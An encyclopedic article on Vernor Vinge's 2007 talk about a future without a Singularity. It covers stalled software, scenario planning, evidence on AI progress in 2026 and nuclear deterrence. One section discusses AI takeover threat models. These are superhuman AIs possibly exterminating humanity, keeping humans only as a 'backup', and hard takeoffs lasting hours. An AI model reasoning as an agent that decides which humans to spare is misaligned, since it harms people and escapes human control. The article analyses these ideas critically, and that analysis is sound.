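# Vernor Vinge's 2007 talk "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

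## The talk and what Vinge meant by a Singularity

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* is a talk that the mathematician, computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave in San Francisco on 15 February 2007. Vinge had done more than anyone to popularise the idea of a technological Singularity, the point at which technology produces minds greater than human ones. He still expected it to happen, but in the talk he supposed that it never would. He described how work on machine intelligence might stall, sketched three courses that human history could then take over tens of thousands of years, and argued that self-sufficient settlements beyond the Earth would give humanity its best chance of long-term survival.

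The Long Now Foundation hosted the talk. It is a non-profit organisation founded in 1996 to encourage people to think on a scale of ten thousand years, and it is building a clock meant to run for that long. Stewart Brand, the foundation's co-founder, started its monthly Seminars About Long-term Thinking in 2003. In *SALT*, Brand (2014) wrote that a speaker talks for most of an hour, the audience hands in questions on cards, and he puts the best of them to the speaker for another half hour. Afterwards he summarises the evening for the members in a few hundred words, which he called the hardest part of the job.

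Vinge spoke at the Cowell Theater in the Fort Mason Center. The fullest written record is the set of web "slides" he posted as *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), which include his diagrams. The blog Centauri Dreams quoted his definition of the Singularity from them the day after the talk, but Vinge kept editing them, and one remark in the notes is dated 11 February 2008. Brand's summary is on the foundation's page for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007). An older foundation page, *What If the Singularity Does Not Happen* (2007), has the same summary with Brand's signature and notes that the foundation filmed the event. KurzweilAI, the website of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, reprinted the talk in March 2007.

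The notes are the better guide to Vinge's wording, since he wrote them himself. Brand's summary is the main written source for Vinge's answers to questions, but Brand left out an important qualification in condensing the talk.

### The definition and the problem it set

In his notes, Vinge called it plausible that people would soon "create (or become) creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". He called this event the Singularity and wrote that what follows it is "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

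Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained that by "singularity" he meant a place where some regularity breaks down and the rules change, so that whatever lies beyond is harder to predict than anything before it. The word comes from mathematics and physics, and some people wrongly take it to mean that some quantity becomes infinite. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essay that made the idea famous, named four routes to the event: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The definition includes the words "or become" because some of these routes make humans themselves superhuman.

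For Vinge, superhuman minds were the essence of a Singularity, and fast technical progress without them did not count as one, even if it brought magnificent computers and great wealth. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s for a rate of change beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them, but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman minds, Vinge foresaw only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In a 2008 conversation, published posthumously in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he went further and said that if nobody makes or becomes anything smarter than a human, the incomprehensible acceleration von Neumann described probably won't happen either. Brand's summary blurs the distinction between technical progress and superhuman minds a little, because it starts with "self-accelerating technologies"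 and then introduces AIs as what drives them.

The claim about unknowability is more open to dispute. Vinge told Orban that the roboticist Hans Moravec had objected to it as early as 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the name, because he thought anyone who took part in the transition would find it smooth and intelligible, and he intended to take part. Vinge allowed that his claim, which holds for humans who stay as they are, might be moot if people grew smarter along the way.

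If nobody can picture the world after the Singularity, and the Singularity is a few decades off, then plans for the year 4000 are worthless, as Vinge granted in his opening lines. That is a serious obstacle for a seminar on long-term thinking. Vinge chose to discuss the case in which the Singularity never arrives, where planning more than fifty years ahead could have great practical importance.

The Long Now Foundation had worried about the idea for years. In a chapter of his book *The Clock of the Long Now*, available as the Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity*, Brand complains that people already treat events a few decades away as "not just unknown, but unknowable", and that haste then starts to look like a virtue. Bruce Sterling, another science fiction writer, had attacked the concept in the same seminar series in June 2004. Sterling (2004), in *The Singularity*, called it "an end-of-history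 notion" that was showing its age and had no business model, and he attributed its force to a failure to define the word "intelligence". He thought Vinge's glut of unabsorbed riches described the present day well.

### Scenarios in place of a forecast

Vinge's answer to the problem was scenario planning, and he had set out his version two years earlier. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, told computing professionals to distrust both trend extrapolations and single grand projections. Planners should instead work out several credible futures near the edges of what is possible and list the symptoms that would show each one approaching. Anyone who sees the symptoms can then exploit that future or perhaps prevent it. His example was the work on oil prices by the founders of Global Business Network (GBN), a consultancy that Brand had helped to start. He admitted that the method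 cannot cover every surprise, and claimed only that it leaves people more flexible than relying entirely on one vision.

At USENIX, Vinge based three of his four scenarios on whether exponential growth in computer hardware would collapse, level off, or continue long enough to produce humanity's successors, which would be the Singularity. The fourth concerned surveillance. The 2007 talk follows the levelling-off scenario over millennia. Vinge had already explored this scenario in his novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, which takes place thousands of years after hardware and software have stopped improving. He was therefore not recanting his views on the Singularity in the talk. Scenario planners are supposed to spend time on futures they do not expect, and Vinge said in his notes that a good science fiction writer should do the same.

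He also assumed that nobody ever invents faster-than-light travel, though he gave no reason in the notes. The long-run danger in his scenarios depends on this assumption, because it keeps humanity in one place for a long time, exposed to whatever happens there. With faster-than-light ships, people could spread across many stars within a few generations, and no single war or natural disaster could reach all of them. Vinge did not rule out faster-than-light technology in all his fiction, and his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* has an interstellar network that uses it.

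### How likely he thought it was

In an "important note" for readers who came across the slides out of context, Vinge wrote that he still regarded the Singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". Brand reported that Vinge called it "the most likely outcome". Centauri Dreams went further, describing him as "not giving up his belief that the Singularity will happen".

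These are different claims. Suppose, using invented figures, that a civilisation-wrecking catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance, a Singularity 30 per cent, and a long human future without one 20 per cent. Vinge's sentence would then be true and Brand's false. The word Brand left out allows that disaster may be the most likely outcome, and Vinge pointed his readers to one catalogue of disasters, *Our Final Hour* by the astronomer Martin Rees.

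Vinge may have dropped the qualifier himself when he spoke, but he kept it nearly everywhere else. At USENIX he called the Singularity "the most likely of the non-disasters". In September 2005 he said it was "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely non-catastrophic prospect. In *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2006 interview that Reason printed in May 2007, he said it "may be the most likely of the noncatastrophes". He used the qualifier so consistently that it seems deliberate, although it fits slightly awkwardly with his additional remark in September 2005 that the Singularity could itself be catastrophic.

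Vinge never gave a probability for catastrophe, but in the *Reason* interview he ranked the things that could prevent a Singularity. He put physical disaster first, especially nuclear war between states. He called it "less likely in my opinion" that people would build the hardware but never learn to connect the parts, and he thought it less likely still that the brain's computing power had been grossly underestimated. The ranking compares these obstacles only with one another, not with the Singularity itself. It still shows that Vinge did not consider a stall in software, the premise of the 2007 talk, the most likely way for his prediction to fail.

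His dates come from the 1993 essay. The writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising such things within thirty years. To avoid the same criticism, Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady growth of hardware. Ten years later, he still found the range reasonable, according to his comments accompanying the essay in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). He joked to *Reason* that he would certainly stand by the first half of the prediction, and added that the Singularity might not happen at all. The notes for a conference talk by Vinge (2010) repeat both the dates and the "non-catastrophic" wording.

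A year later, in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, he told Ottinger (2011) that he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, "barring catastrophes such as world nuclear war". This is a stronger claim than the one in the 2007 notes, although both set catastrophe aside. The Singularity could be the likeliest of several survivable outcomes with a probability of only 30 or 40 per cent, but being surprised by its absence implies odds well above even. The 1993 essay did not include the condition about catastrophes. Vinge later told Marshall, in *time will tell*, that he should have pointed out then that unrelated disasters could derail the whole process, and he referred to the 2007 talk as where he had dealt with this.

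### Four hours, and humans as a backup

Brand's summary also includes the evening's best-known exchange, about whether superhuman AIs would exterminate humanity. Vinge was not convinced that they would. He thought they would probably be wise enough to keep humans as a fallback intelligence, since humans can function "without massive connectivity". Brand then asked how long the AIs would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, and Vinge answered, "About four hours."

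It is in the summary for its humor and should not be treated as an estimate, but it fits Vinge's other remarks about speed. In September 2005 he distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff but called a hard one "a Very Bad Thing", closer to a natural disaster than to a social change and quite possibly beyond any rational planning. In 2008 he told Orban that the transition could happen "in an afternoon", and that most of his friends found such speed unbelievable but he did not.

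Four hours of danger is therefore not very reassuring, because a short period helps only if the AIs cannot do much within it. In the 1993 essay, Vinge imagined a mind that runs a million times faster than its keepers. At that rate, four hours would give it about 450 years of thought.

Vinge gave his reasons for the backup claim in the 2010 notes, under the heading "Life considered as subroutine-threaded code". He compared higher forms of life, which depend on lower ones, to a program that consists of calls to simpler routines and cannot run without them. He suggested that machines might never overcome some of their deficiencies compared with living things. He argued that even if machines did break free of their dependence on lower forms, they should still welcome the presence of ordinary humans, because existential disasters can happen to any kind of being and "Humans are the all-purpose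 backup".

The backup argument is attractive because it relies on the AIs' self-interest rather than their kindness. In 1993 Vinge had admired the statistician I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which says to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you, but he complained that the payoff for obeying it was hard to articulate. The backup argument provides a payoff. Its core is also sound, because a good backup fails for different reasons than the thing it protects. People would survive an electromagnetic pulse, for example, but Vinge had warned at USENIX that semiconductors were so uniform and widespread that a single threat of this kind might disable them all.

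Humans kept as a backup would need enough knowledge and industry to rebuild a machine civilisation, and people with that much industry could also build a rival or attack the AIs they were meant to insure. A cautious AI might prefer spare copies of itself in shielded vaults or on other planets, which would pose no threat if they shared its aims. The human reserve could also be small. The argument gives an AI a reason to spare the last few thousand people, but it does not cover the other billions or how the few would live. Vinge had written in 1993 that extinction might not be the scariest possibility, and asked readers to think of how humans treat animals. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, found people at a San Francisco conference that September weighing much the same choice, between life as pets and the conversion of the whole Earth,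 humans included, into computing material.

If events after the Singularity are as far beyond us as opera is beyond a flatworm, then Vinge had no basis for saying what the AIs would find it prudent to keep. He could reply that any agent that wants to go on existing has a use for insurance, however strange its other thoughts. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the AIs want to go on existing and have had time to work out what threatens them. In the comments he added to his essay in 2003, Vinge described the worst hard takeoff he could think of, in which two states race each other to superhuman power and, in the last few hours, human judgment gives way to "some very destructive goals".

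## How progress towards AI could stall: the Age of Failed Dreams

In the future Vinge described in his notes, the Singularity doesn't happen because programmers never learn how to "do the software" or, in more mystical terms, "find the soul in the hardware". Computers keep getting faster for a while, but nobody can turn the extra speed into intelligence, and eventually the hardware stops improving too. Vinge called the early years of this world the Age of Failed Dreams, and all three of his long-range scenarios start from it.

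### From failed software to stalled hardware

The first symptom on his list is that software creation remains "the province of software engineering". His USENIX talk of April 2005 explains why this is a sign of failure. Vinge (2005) predicted that as a Singularity approached, programming would come to resemble evolution, embryology or teaching. Engineering works when somebody can specify the product in advance, so it is poorly suited to what he called "Mongo Projects", very large systems that people badly want but can describe only vaguely. If programmers never find another way to work, their attempts to exploit more powerful machines fail more and more spectacularly.

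Vinge imagined failures so severe that no amount of money could disguise them and the customer could only walk away. Automation would make some of these failures deadly. He noted that human flight controllers sometimes cause a collision between two planes, whereas one programming error in a system without human controllers might make twelve collide at once.

In Vinge's scenario, customers who cannot use the speed they already have stop paying for more. Manufacturers then relax their schedules, and Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, ends even though no physical limit is near. This is the most distinctive step in the argument, because people who predict the end of Moore's Law usually cite heat and the size of atoms rather than weak sales. The doubling has always depended on companies investing in the next generation of chips,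 which they do because they expect to sell them.

Materials research stagnates next, partly because it depends on new generations of computers. This could make the stall hard to reverse, because if demand for faster chips came back a generation later, manufacturers might lack the science they needed.

Data storage keeps improving the longest because its structure is simple and highly regular. A memory chip repeats one small cell billions of times, so improving the cell improves most of the chip, while a processor contains many different circuits that must work together. Extra storage is also useful without cleverer software, since a disk twice the size holds twice as many films. Vinge therefore expected this world to have superb audio-visual entertainment and very large databases, but no software that could properly exploit the data.

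In Vinge's scenario, strong AI, his term for machine intelligence at or above the human level in every area, never arrives. Nor does anyone build technologies that would require something like it, such as general assemblers, machines that could make almost any object molecule by molecule. By 2040, most people are not surprised, though nerds wander around old-folks homes asking where the Singularity is.

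He saw some consolation in Edelson's Law, which he credited to Steve Edelson. According to this law, the number of important insights nobody is making grows exponentially with time. If a field's findings double every ten years but its researchers can absorb only a fixed number, the neglected findings grow about as fast as the total. The possible connections between findings grow faster, since 1,000 findings make about 500,000 pairs and 2,000 make about two million. Vinge thought human minds might begin to catch up if progress slowed, although he suspected that biologists would still fill their databases faster than anyone could analyse them.

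Vinge used the law differently in his two talks. In April 2005 he listed the unmade inventions among the symptoms of a stall. In 2007 he blamed them on breakneck progress, which would make a stall a partial remedy. This implies that science could go on producing discoveries long after computers had stopped improving, by working through the backlog. Programmers might also find time to rewrite a century of "really crummy software" cleanly and rationally, though Vinge doubted they would ("Yeah, right").

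### The FBI and air traffic control

In his summary of Vinge's talk, Brand wrote that billion-dollar software projects "simply do not run", and said this had already happened at the FBI, in air traffic control and at the Internal Revenue Service. Vinge's notes don't mention any of these examples. Official audits of the FBI and air traffic control projects support part of the argument.

The FBI's Trilogy project was meant to replace the bureau's computers and the software in which agents kept their case files. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005), the hardware arrived late and over budget. Field offices had 22,251 new workstations by the end of 2002, and the contractor completed the network in April 2004. By then the expected cost had risen from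 $238.6 million to $339.8 million. The new case software, the Virtual Case File, never came into full use. The FBI rejected the first version in December 2003 because of 17 problems with its functions and basic design. After more than three years and $170 million, nearly $51 million over the original estimate, the FBI had only a prototype on trial in Louisiana, which passed its data to the old system to create paper files.

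The air traffic project was far larger. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned an Advanced Automation System to replace controllers' computers and workstations. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, found that the estimated cost had grown from $2.5 billion in 1983 to $7.6 billion and that the project was eight years behind schedule (GAO 1995). The FAA split the system into three smaller projects, at an estimated $6 billion, and accepted that it would get less capability for the money.

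Brand's description fits neither case exactly. The FBI's software did fail to run, but all of Trilogy cost only about half a billion dollars. The air traffic system cost billions, but the FAA cut it down instead of abandoning it. The auditors blamed management more than any limit on what people can program. At the FBI they found vague and shifting requirements and weak contracts. Dillingham (1998), in *Air Traffic Control*, told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA's methods of buying software were "ad hoc, sometimes chaotic". Better managers could correct much of this, though Vinge might have replied that vague requirements are what define a Mongo Project.

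Failed software gave both the FBI and the FAA reasons to keep spending on computers, which is a bigger problem for Vinge's argument. The FBI scrapped the Virtual Case File in 2005 and, according to the Niskanen Center's *Sentinel or the case of the high price of technical delivery risk*, immediately launched a larger and more expensive replacement. While the FAA waited for its new system, it moved old software onto newer machines at five control centres, and by 1998 it expected to spend another $160 million keeping its main computers running. Private companies might give up sooner, but project failures alone do not have to reduce demand for hardware.

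### Earlier versions of the argument

Vinge had been challenging his own idea of the Singularity since 1993, although he had not previously given a talk that followed the consequences across thousands of years. Publicity for the 2007 talk, quoted in Portigal's *Vinge Binge*, wrongly described him as challenging the idea "for the first time".

In the 1993 essay, Vinge asked what symptoms to expect if no Singularity was coming. He mentioned the arguments of Roger Penrose and John Searle against machine minds, and a 1992 workshop whose participants disagreed about the computing power of the brain. Most thought computers would match it in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave the machines of the day ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Closing that gap would take about 33 doublings, or 66 years at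 one every two years, far beyond Vinge's deadline of 2030.

Vinge wrote that if the minority or the philosophical critics were right, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. In the 2007 talk, manufacturers instead slow their development of better chips because too few customers want them.

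In the April 2005 scenario, "Legacy Software Forever", hardware designers might run out of inventiveness, or programmers might find that they could not manage complexity above a certain limit. Programmers would then choose between digging through old code and rewriting what already existed. That September, Vinge (2005) made weak demand an explicit symptom, listing hardware demand that does not keep up with Moore's Law alongside failing software projects and software too poor to support radical hardware research.

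Both 2005 talks also contain a rule that he called "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law" in April. The greatest possible effectiveness of a software system, it runs, grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If H stands for hardware, S for software and k for a constant, then

S = k log₂(H)

With 2¹⁰ units of hardware, about a thousand, S is 10k. A thousand times more hardware, or 2²⁰ units, doubles S to 20k, but the next thousandfold increase raises it by only half, to 30k. If hardware starts at one unit and doubles every two years, then after t years H = 2^(t/2) and S = kt/2, so software improves by the same amount each year while hardware grows exponentially.

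The 2007 notes do not contain this formula, but it would explain why demand fades. Each doubling of the hardware adds the same amount, k, to effectiveness. That is a 10 per cent improvement for a customer with 2¹⁰ units of hardware, 5 per cent at 2²⁰ and about 3 per cent at 2³⁰, so every upgrade is harder to justify than the last. Vinge did not define "effectiveness", so the rule cannot be tested precisely. Its weak point is the constant k, which assumes that programmers never discover better methods.

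### The symptoms in 2025 and 2026

Programmers did find another way to work. Developers of large language models train them instead of specifying most of what they will do. Pretraining teaches a model to predict enormous quantities of text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it skills such as solving science problems and writing code. This is close to the "training/teaching" that Vinge associated with an approaching Singularity, and it also exploits the very large databases he expected to lie idle.

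His logarithmic rule plausibly describes such models when nothing else changes, because each further reduction in their errors then requires developers to multiply the computing power they use. But other things have changed. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs were tiny by commercial standards, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models, but k has evidently not stayed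 constant.

The most dramatic evidence of acceleration comes from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of its models in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

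The bend's significance is unclear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reported the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that it might be an artefact of measurement, though he doubted this himself. A forum commenter, gw (2026), suggested in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. Even on this account, the underlying progress is real. METR acknowledged in a note of 5 December, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), that two broader indexes of capability show no matching break.

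Mowshowitz pointed out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models released almost three years apart. Progress had moved to the later stages of training, so anyone watching loss alone in late 2025 could have thought that Vinge's stall had begun. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributed much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, which the research group attributed to models trained to reason.

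Demand for hardware has grown, contrary to Vinge's forecast. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports this rate from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. At that rate, training compute grows about 28-fold in two years, while Moore's Law would double it. Much of the difference has to come from buying more chips and running them for longer. The figure is therefore little help in judging whether chips themselves are improving on schedule, but it is evidence of demand, so if Moore's Law is faltering, a shortage of customers is not the reason.

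Success in software can even increase the need for hardware. The main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as AP (2026) reported it, was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, but relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders cannot fully check the assessment. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put AI's share below half, using a model in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour and C is the computing power available for experiments. In this model, doubling labour alone raises progress by only 46 per cent, while doubling both inputs doubles it. A company whose AI does more of the research therefore has good reason to buy more computers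 to test the ideas. This is the opposite of Vinge's scenario, in which useless software destroys the market for hardware.

Two steps of the chain have therefore not happened, since developers have learned to turn hardware into more capable software and demand has not collapsed. New computers keep arriving, so the cause Vinge gave for the stagnation of materials research is absent. Large projects can still go wrong, as they did before 2007, without triggering the other steps. Only the last step still matches the world of 2026, because nobody has built a general assembler and AI does not yet equal people in every area. This is weak evidence for his mechanism, since the same would be true if these technologies were merely late.

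Demand for chips could still disappear. AI companies are buying them partly for products they hope to sell later, and if those products disappointed customers, orders could fall quickly. The chain of events Vinge described would then start from a much higher level of technology than he imagined.

### What the broken chain leaves open

Vinge offered the software failure as one plausible explanation for a world without a Singularity. Ruling it out would still leave others, including nuclear war, which he considered more likely. Useful software can also fall well short of a Singularity in Vinge's sense. A model can predict text well, score highly on tests and do a great deal of valuable work, but if it lags behind people in judgement or originality, it does not meet his definition.

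Rapid progress may also fail to lead to an intelligence explosion. Some improvements in algorithms help much only in very large training runs, so AI researchers with a fixed supply of computers might reach a limit on what their discoveries can achieve. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrated this with invented numbers, in which one technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. He concluded that the effect is real but probably small, given how he thinks AI companies measure their progress. He asked the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

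People might also choose to slow down, a possibility that Vinge's chain leaves out. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and stay below each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Lorica noted one drawback, that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. In 1993 Vinge dismissed the whole approach, arguing that all advances in automation bring such a competitive advantage that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". If he was wrong, the Singularity could fail to arrive even if the software works.

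## Three futures without a Singularity, and which Vinge thought likely

If the Singularity never arrives, human history may continue for tens of thousands of years, and Vinge wanted to show all of it in one graph. He drew a version of this graph for each of his three scenarios: A Return to MADness, which ends in nuclear war; The Golden Age, a long and prosperous peace; and The Wheel of Time, in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers.

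### A graph with no dates

In his notes, Vinge explained that he was plotting an aspect of technology against population, rather than either against time. According to Brand's summary of the talk, the vertical axis is the power of the largest single source humans control, and the horizontal axis is the number of people. Both scales are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. The curve starts at the lower left, 50,000 years ago, with 0.3 kilowatts and fewer than 100,000 people. It passes through steam engines, at one megawatt and a billion people, and reaches the 13-gigawatt power plants of Vinge's day.

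Over that span, the power of the largest source grew by a factor of about 43 million. Population grew by a factor of about 66,000, assuming it rose from 100,000 to 6.6 billion in 2007. Up to the steam engine, the two grew by roughly similar factors, about 3,300 for power and 10,000 for population. Since then, power has grown by a factor of 13,000 and population by less than seven, so the line climbs diagonally for most of its length and then turns steeply upwards.

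Vinge pointed out that even the Black Death "makes barely a nick" in this line. If a plague kills a quarter of all people, the line on a diagram ten centimetres wide moves less than three millimetres to the left. It doesn't drop, because the survivors keep their mills and ships, and it retraces its path as the population recovers. Vinge suggested that the line is this smooth either because humans are steady or because "maybe we haven't seen the whole story".

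The logarithmic scale makes the Black Death look small, and it would make much worse events look small too. A war that killed half of humanity would move the line only about six millimetres. Because the graph has no time axis, an afternoon can take up as much of the line as ten thousand years. A slave empire and a free republic would sit at the same point if they had equal populations and equal dams.

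Vinge connected height on the graph with destructive potential, and warned that going too far up or to the right would probably be disastrous for civilisation on Earth. Power plants are a poor measure of that danger, because a one-megaton bomb releases almost at once about as much energy as a 13-gigawatt plant generates in nearly four days.

### A Return to MADness

The name refers to Mutually Assured Destruction (MAD), nuclear deterrence in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Vinge thought that people in 2007 were so frightened of nuclear terrorism that they had forgotten "the narrow passage of 1970-1990", when the superpowers could have fired tens of thousands of warheads within days, perhaps without anyone making a political decision to start a war. In his scenario, environmental stress pushes states back into nuclear confrontation. Brand adds that a Singularity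 might have cured that stress. One "bad afternoon" the states fight the war, and the line shoots back across the top of the graph as the population collapses.

In Brand's account of what follows, humanity blasts itself back to the Stone Age and then gradually dwindles to extinction. But the text of Vinge's notes mentions only "a very plausible civilization killer".

The extinction is the hardest part to defend, partly because of Vinge's own doubts. He wrote that, like many people, he was sceptical of both Jonathan Schell's book *The Fate of the Earth* and the TTAPS study. The study, named after its authors' initials, claimed that smoke from burning cities would darken and chill the planet in a "nuclear winter". Explosions and fallout would leave large parts of the world inhabited, so a war could cause extinction only through some global effect of this kind that killed the survivors, and neither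 Vinge nor Brand named another one. But Vinge stressed how uncertain the effects of an all-out exchange were. He also argued that the worst case keeps getting worse, because MAD planners constantly raise the level of damage they consider acceptable and then devote enormous resources to exceeding it.

Six years later, the website Edge asked its contributors what people should be worried about. Vinge (2013) answered in *MADness* that war between great powers under MAD would come first in any ranking of threats by likelihood times destructiveness. He gave no figures, but hypothetical ones show how such a ranking works. An asteroid with a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, while a war with a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing two billion has one of 20 million.

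The result depends on what counts as destruction. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined existential risks as those that threaten humanity's entire future, and argued that on many theories of value even a small reduction in them is enormously valuable. Anyone who counts future generations this way will care much more about whether a nuclear war leaves survivors who can recover than about how many people it kills immediately.

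Vinge accepted the usual objection that a MAD war benefits no one, and he thought American and Soviet leaders' sincere fear of it explained much of the world's survival. But the twentieth century was the only test, and he thought humanity had passed it more by luck than wisdom. The danger builds slowly, through rivalries and alliances like those before the First World War, then unfolds through automated systems too fast for human judgement. He usually worried about "Breakers", the small minority who use technology to destroy. MAD frightened him more because it puts hundreds of thousands of the most capable "Makers" to work on the destruction. Guterl (2012) saw less danger, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the end of the Cold War had weakened the threat of nuclear Armageddon and that the biggest problems now came from commercial technologies.

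### The nuclear rivalry of 2026

Events since then support Vinge's view. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, noted that this left the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two sides worked out a replacement.

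Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association called this "useful but woefully insufficient". Their countries had made the same declaration with Britain and France in 2022, and the five have held formal talks since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. There are still no negotiations on a new treaty. An analyst quoted in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026) said China had avoided committing to three-way nuclear negotiations, which it considers unfair.

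The arsenals have started to grow again too. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimated in *World nuclear forces* that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 warheads available for use in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year before. Some of the increase reflects a new estimate of Russia's forces rather than new weapons. About 4,000 warheads were on missiles or at bomber bases, and more than 2,100 of these were on high alert. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands Vinge remembered from the Cold War, but still enough to cause a catastrophe within hours.

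In 2013 Vinge asked how "n-way MADness", a nuclear standoff with more than two sides, would affect the risk of war. China's build-up makes the question urgent. Kristensen and Korda put its arsenal at about 620 warheads and estimated that it already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. An American force large enough to deter Russia and China together might look to each of them like preparation for a first strike. Conflicts between smaller nuclear powers are also dangerous. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace research institute's yearbook. Both countries took steps to avoid escalation.

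The revival differs from Vinge's story in two ways. SIPRI attributes the growing danger mainly to new weapons, the breakdown of arms control and geopolitical tension, and gives environmental stress much less weight. The revival also happened while software was improving rapidly, so a return to MAD does not require an Age of Failed Dreams. Vinge's worry about automation is harder to check. Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many nuclear command systems, but they assume states use it mainly for jobs such as maintenance and training, not for launch decisions.

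Vinge hoped the public would see full-blown MAD planning coming and resist it. Governments are making this harder by disclosing less about their nuclear weapons. Britain and France no longer publish the size of their arsenals, and the official declarations from which outsiders learned about American and Russian deployments ended with New START.

### The Golden Age

Vinge included The Golden Age to balance the pessimism of MADness. The population settles at around three billion, by Brand's account, and civilisation rises peacefully into "the long, good time". The population decline is benign and leaves everyone with a high standard of living. If each generation were a quarter smaller than the one before, the population would fall from 6.6 billion to 2.8 billion in only three generations. On Vinge's graph, this peaceful decline moves the line slightly further left than a war that killed half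 of humanity.

Much later, both power and population rise again. Vinge supposed people had decided that a large happy population was better than a small happy one, though he conceded that "the reverse could be argued" and that they might try both. He thought that after 20,000 or 50,000 years the species would probably become something greater, even without a Singularity.

Vinge compared the scenario to *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* (1969) by the molecular biologist Gunther Stent. Stent thought progress was ending because it had succeeded. In his view, science was running short of fundamental discoveries, artists had few conventions left to break, and people who grew up in security were losing the drive to achieve more. He expected a contented society of leisure. People in Vinge's scenario would be similarly comfortable but have much more to do, since they would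 need thousands of years to work through the insights that, by Edelson's Law, earlier generations had missed.

Vinge's Golden Age depends on education. He believed that human psychology could change within a generation, and that people with hope, information and communication quickly start "behaving with wisdom exceeding the elites". The internet would speed this up, and Brand mentions Wikipedia as an early example of the tolerance and wise self-interest involved.

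In notes for a talk on technology and populism, Vinge (2010) explained how this might work. In his account, most people are good-hearted and mainly want to look after their own affairs. Networks immediately reward them for constructive acts, such as answering a question or closing a deal, and create shared interests between otherwise hostile groups. He then asked whether this was "just wishful thinking". He admitted that ten years earlier he would have expected vandals to cripple anything like Wikipedia, but its success had made him more hopeful.

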